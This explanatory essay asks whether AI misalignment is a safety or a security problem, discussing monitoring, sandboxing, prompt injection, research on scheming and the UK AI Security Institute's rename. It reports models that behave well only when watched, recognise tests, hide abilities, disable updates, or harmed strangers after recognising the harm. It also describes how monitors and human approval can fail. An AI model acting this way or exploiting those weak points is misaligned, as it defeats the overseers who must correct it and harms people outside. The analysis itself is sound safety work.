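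Monitoring a model's real work offers the best chance of discovering whether it behaves differently outside tests. However, monitoring can reveal only misbehaviour that leaves a visible trace, and bad advice may look like an honest mistake. A model that behaves well whenever it seems to be watched might keep doing so under permanent monitoring, but relying on that would be risky.

Human approval would stop the actions on the company's list, unless a long run of harmless requests had made the approver careless. The effect of training is unknown because developers usually measure it with tests, and the model may recognise that it is being tested.

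#### The developer's internal model

A company that builds AI may want its own models to change code, start training runs and analyse the results. A misaligned model could do the most damage with these same powers, but removing them would prevent the model from doing the work the company wants. A sandbox can keep the model off the internet, but the training code, the other models and perhaps the monitoring software are inside the sandbox with it.

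The Singapore Consensus reports that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that people may therefore struggle to verify the oversight system. Monitoring is weaker if the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, because both may have the same fault. Human approval is also weak, because a model can produce far more code and analysis than people can review. Reviewers therefore have to rely on summaries, which a model may also have written.

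Training matters most here but is also hardest to rely on, because the model may still be in training when it starts work and could pass on its faults if it helps train its successor. Outside agencies can advise on such systems, but they have much less opportunity to see them than to see products on sale.

Every control in the table works at least partly against some failure that has no attacker, so the security approach covers part of misalignment. It works best when someone can name the harmful action beforehand and the agent can do its job without taking that action. Neither condition holds reliably for the internal model.

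### Whether safety and security are different subjects

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, use intent to decide which field a problem belongs to. Safety covers unintended harm, including harm from misaligned objectives, and security covers deliberate attacks. They compare this to the difference between a message damaged by a noisy line and one altered by an attacker. The receiver can detect accidental damage by recalculating a checksum, a number the sender calculates from the message and sends with it. But an attacker can calculate a new checksum for the altered message, so detecting an attack requires a code calculated with a secret key.

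The checksum comparison is useful for misalignment because a test can fail in the same way. An ordinary test catches accidental errors well, but it is much less reliable if the model can recognise the test and respond to it. The tester then needs methods designed for an opponent, even though nobody outside the system has attacked it.

*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes safety from security partly by what needs protection. Safety usually means preventing a system from harming the world, and security means protecting the system from malicious outsiders. By this definition, the attack on the software project was a safety failure of AISI's test and a security problem for the project's maintainer.

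Qi and colleagues also explain why safety and security engineers estimate risk differently. Safety engineers can often calculate the probability of an accident from past accidents. A fault might occur by chance only once in a million tasks, but an attacker who learns how to trigger it can cause it every time, so security engineers plan for the worst case.

Neither method fits a misaligned model well, because such a model may search for weaknesses as persistently as an attacker without aiming to cause harm. Rescorla plans for the worst case by assuming the model is malicious. By contrast, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) defines security as protection from malicious actors "other than the model itself", so a security team could do its whole job under that definition without addressing the model's own misconduct.

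Qi and colleagues warn that such differences in terminology can affect policy. If researchers ask for rules on "AI safety" and mean to include attacks, officials who use the term more narrowly may leave attacks out. Misalignment could be left out in a similar way if a government assigns AI to its cyber agency as a security matter and assumes that the agency also tests what goals models pursue, which is mostly outside the agency's work.

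Singhal makes a stronger criticism of the frameworks in which AI developers set out when a new model needs extra safeguards. An international standard defines safety as freedom from intolerable risk, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's values. In computing, security often means enforcing a policy written by the system's owner. Singhal concludes that the frameworks mainly deliver security, because the developers choose the boundary and then check whether the model stays inside it.

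He compares this to a gun in a locked safe. The gun is secure if only its owner can open the safe, but people are safe only if the owner doesn't shoot anyone. Similarly, a recruitment agent that stays within its permissions is secure, even if it unfairly rejects half the applicants. The criticism applies less to the Five Eyes guidance, which recommends analysing a whole system starting from the losses people want to avoid. But the company that owns the agent still decides which losses to count.

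#### Prompt injection as an alignment failure

Some researchers treat prompt injection as partly an alignment problem. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) includes it in a list of ten alignment failures, along with deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth). The reasoning is that the developer intended the model to treat a web page as information, so a model that obeys the page is not behaving as intended.

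*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) classes direct prompt injection as a violation of "task alignment", because the user's request conflicts with the objective the developer set. "Alignment" has a narrower meaning here than in most AI safety research. It covers whether an agent has the authority to pursue its objective, but not whether the model acquired aims of its own.

Lin and colleagues classify prompt injection as a security problem but see a link to alignment, because a model is easier to inject if poorly chosen training objectives have made it too trusting. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) offers some evidence for this. It describes agents that represent one person in dealings with others, and argues that training a model to help whoever is speaking makes it a poor representative. In tests of 13 leading models, some refused requests they should have accepted.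 Better prompts and further training reduced the harm, but only by moving the models along a trade-off between leaking information and refusing too often.

Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity argues in his blog post *AIjacking Goes Beyond Prompt Injection* (mbgsec, 2025) that the term "prompt injection" has misled people, because it suggests that bad content enters from outside and corrupts a well-behaved AI. He thinks the real problem is that "AI inherently does not follow instructions" and may pursue its user's goals, an attacker's or its own. He criticises security teams for concentrating on the perimeter around a model and neglecting the model itself.

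His diagnosis covers misalignment better than his remedy does. He proposes the term "AI hijacking" to draw attention to what an attacker could do with an agent's access, but the term doesn't cover an agent that disables updates by itself. In its own research programme, AISI treats prompt injection as a third party's attack on an otherwise benign system and assigns loss of control to separate teams.

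The choice of category affects who works on the problem more than what a company should do about it. If prompt injection is partly an alignment failure, better alignment could make it rarer, and progress against injection might teach researchers something about alignment. But solving one problem would not necessarily solve the other. A model that resisted every planted instruction could still score job applications at zero just to empty its queue, and even a model with perfectly good aims could believe a false statement in a CV.

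### Words such as "deceptive" and "rogue"

How people describe a model's behaviour also influences which remedies they look for. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by AISI staff, criticised research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly and strategically pursues misaligned goals. It compared the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which enthusiastic researchers collected striking anecdotes and read human meaning into them. That research collapsed after one of them, Herb Terrace, recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee and found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted many of the signs.

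Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in many studies of AI. In one, researchers told a model to answer dangerous questions wrongly and reported that it could strategically hide its abilities, but the result was equally consistent with the model following instructions. Other studies placed models in elaborate stories where acting unethically was almost the only way to reach the goal. These studies show that a model can act this way, but give little idea of how often it would do so elsewhere.

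Summerfield and colleagues also questioned the evidence that models know when they are being tested. In one study, models read conversation transcripts and identified which ones came from tests with better than chance accuracy. Summerfield and colleagues replied that a program may tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. They also objected to the word "pretending", because it isn't clear what pretence means for a system that can take on many roles and may have no fixed identity.

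Their criticism came a year before the attacks on outsiders, and newer evidence addresses part of it. In its replays, AISI compared different conditions and counted the results, and the original attack targeted real people rather than fictional characters. Some models also wrote, unprompted, during their tasks that they might be in a test. But most of the follow-up experiments were still simulations, and AISI researchers later used the phrase "motivated reasoning", which also comes from human psychology.

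The dispute often makes no difference to a security team, which has to block the fake accounts either way, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to retrain the model. A model that played a role suggested by its instructions may need clearer instructions, whereas one that had learned to hide its conduct may need different training, and punishing the visible signs could teach it to hide them better.

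Singhal has a different worry about language, which is that people who say a model has "gone rogue" hold it solely responsible for the failure and overlook the people who chose its training data, wrote its principles, gave it tools and set its goal. AISI's exercise partly supports him, because the testers had left the internet connection open and given some agents faulty instructions. But different models behaved very differently under the same arrangements, so training is part of the explanation as well as the choices people made at the time of the test. People were responsible for the training too.

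Schneier prefers the word "genie", meaning a being that grants a wish in a way nobody wanted. The term doesn't suggest rebellion, and it emphasises the gap between an instruction and its purpose. It fits the disabled updates very well but Mythos 5 less well, because in AISI's replays that model identified the harm when asked and still carried on.

### The UK institute's change of name

The argument over terms became political in February 2025, when the UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would gain a criminal misuse team and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work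 "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

Critics disagreed about what was wrong with the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, told Fortune (2025) that a narrower approach could leave a range of harms to people and society unaddressed. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* objected to the new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and warned that advanced models have cyber vulnerabilities that could themselves threaten national security. The Center for Data Innovation's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025) complained that the institute was still concentrating on "narrow AI risk" when it could have become a centre for putting AI to good use.

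AISI's later work covered the risk of future AI getting out of control, although Fortune had also asked Hogarth why the institute no longer focused on it. The institute recruited teams for control and alignment, funded outside alignment research and investigated why Mythos 5 had attacked strangers. The worry about bias had a firmer basis, because the government had said openly that the institute would not focus on bias.

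"Security" has two meanings here, which Singhal conflates by treating the institute's new name as an explicit move from safety to security. In the institute's name, the word refers mainly to national security and crime, and covers any AI risk serious enough to threaten the public. The NCSC uses it to mean protecting computer systems and the people who depend on them. A model that deceives its developers can therefore be a security risk in the institute's sense even if it never breaks into a computer, and access controls and firewalls would not necessarily stop it.
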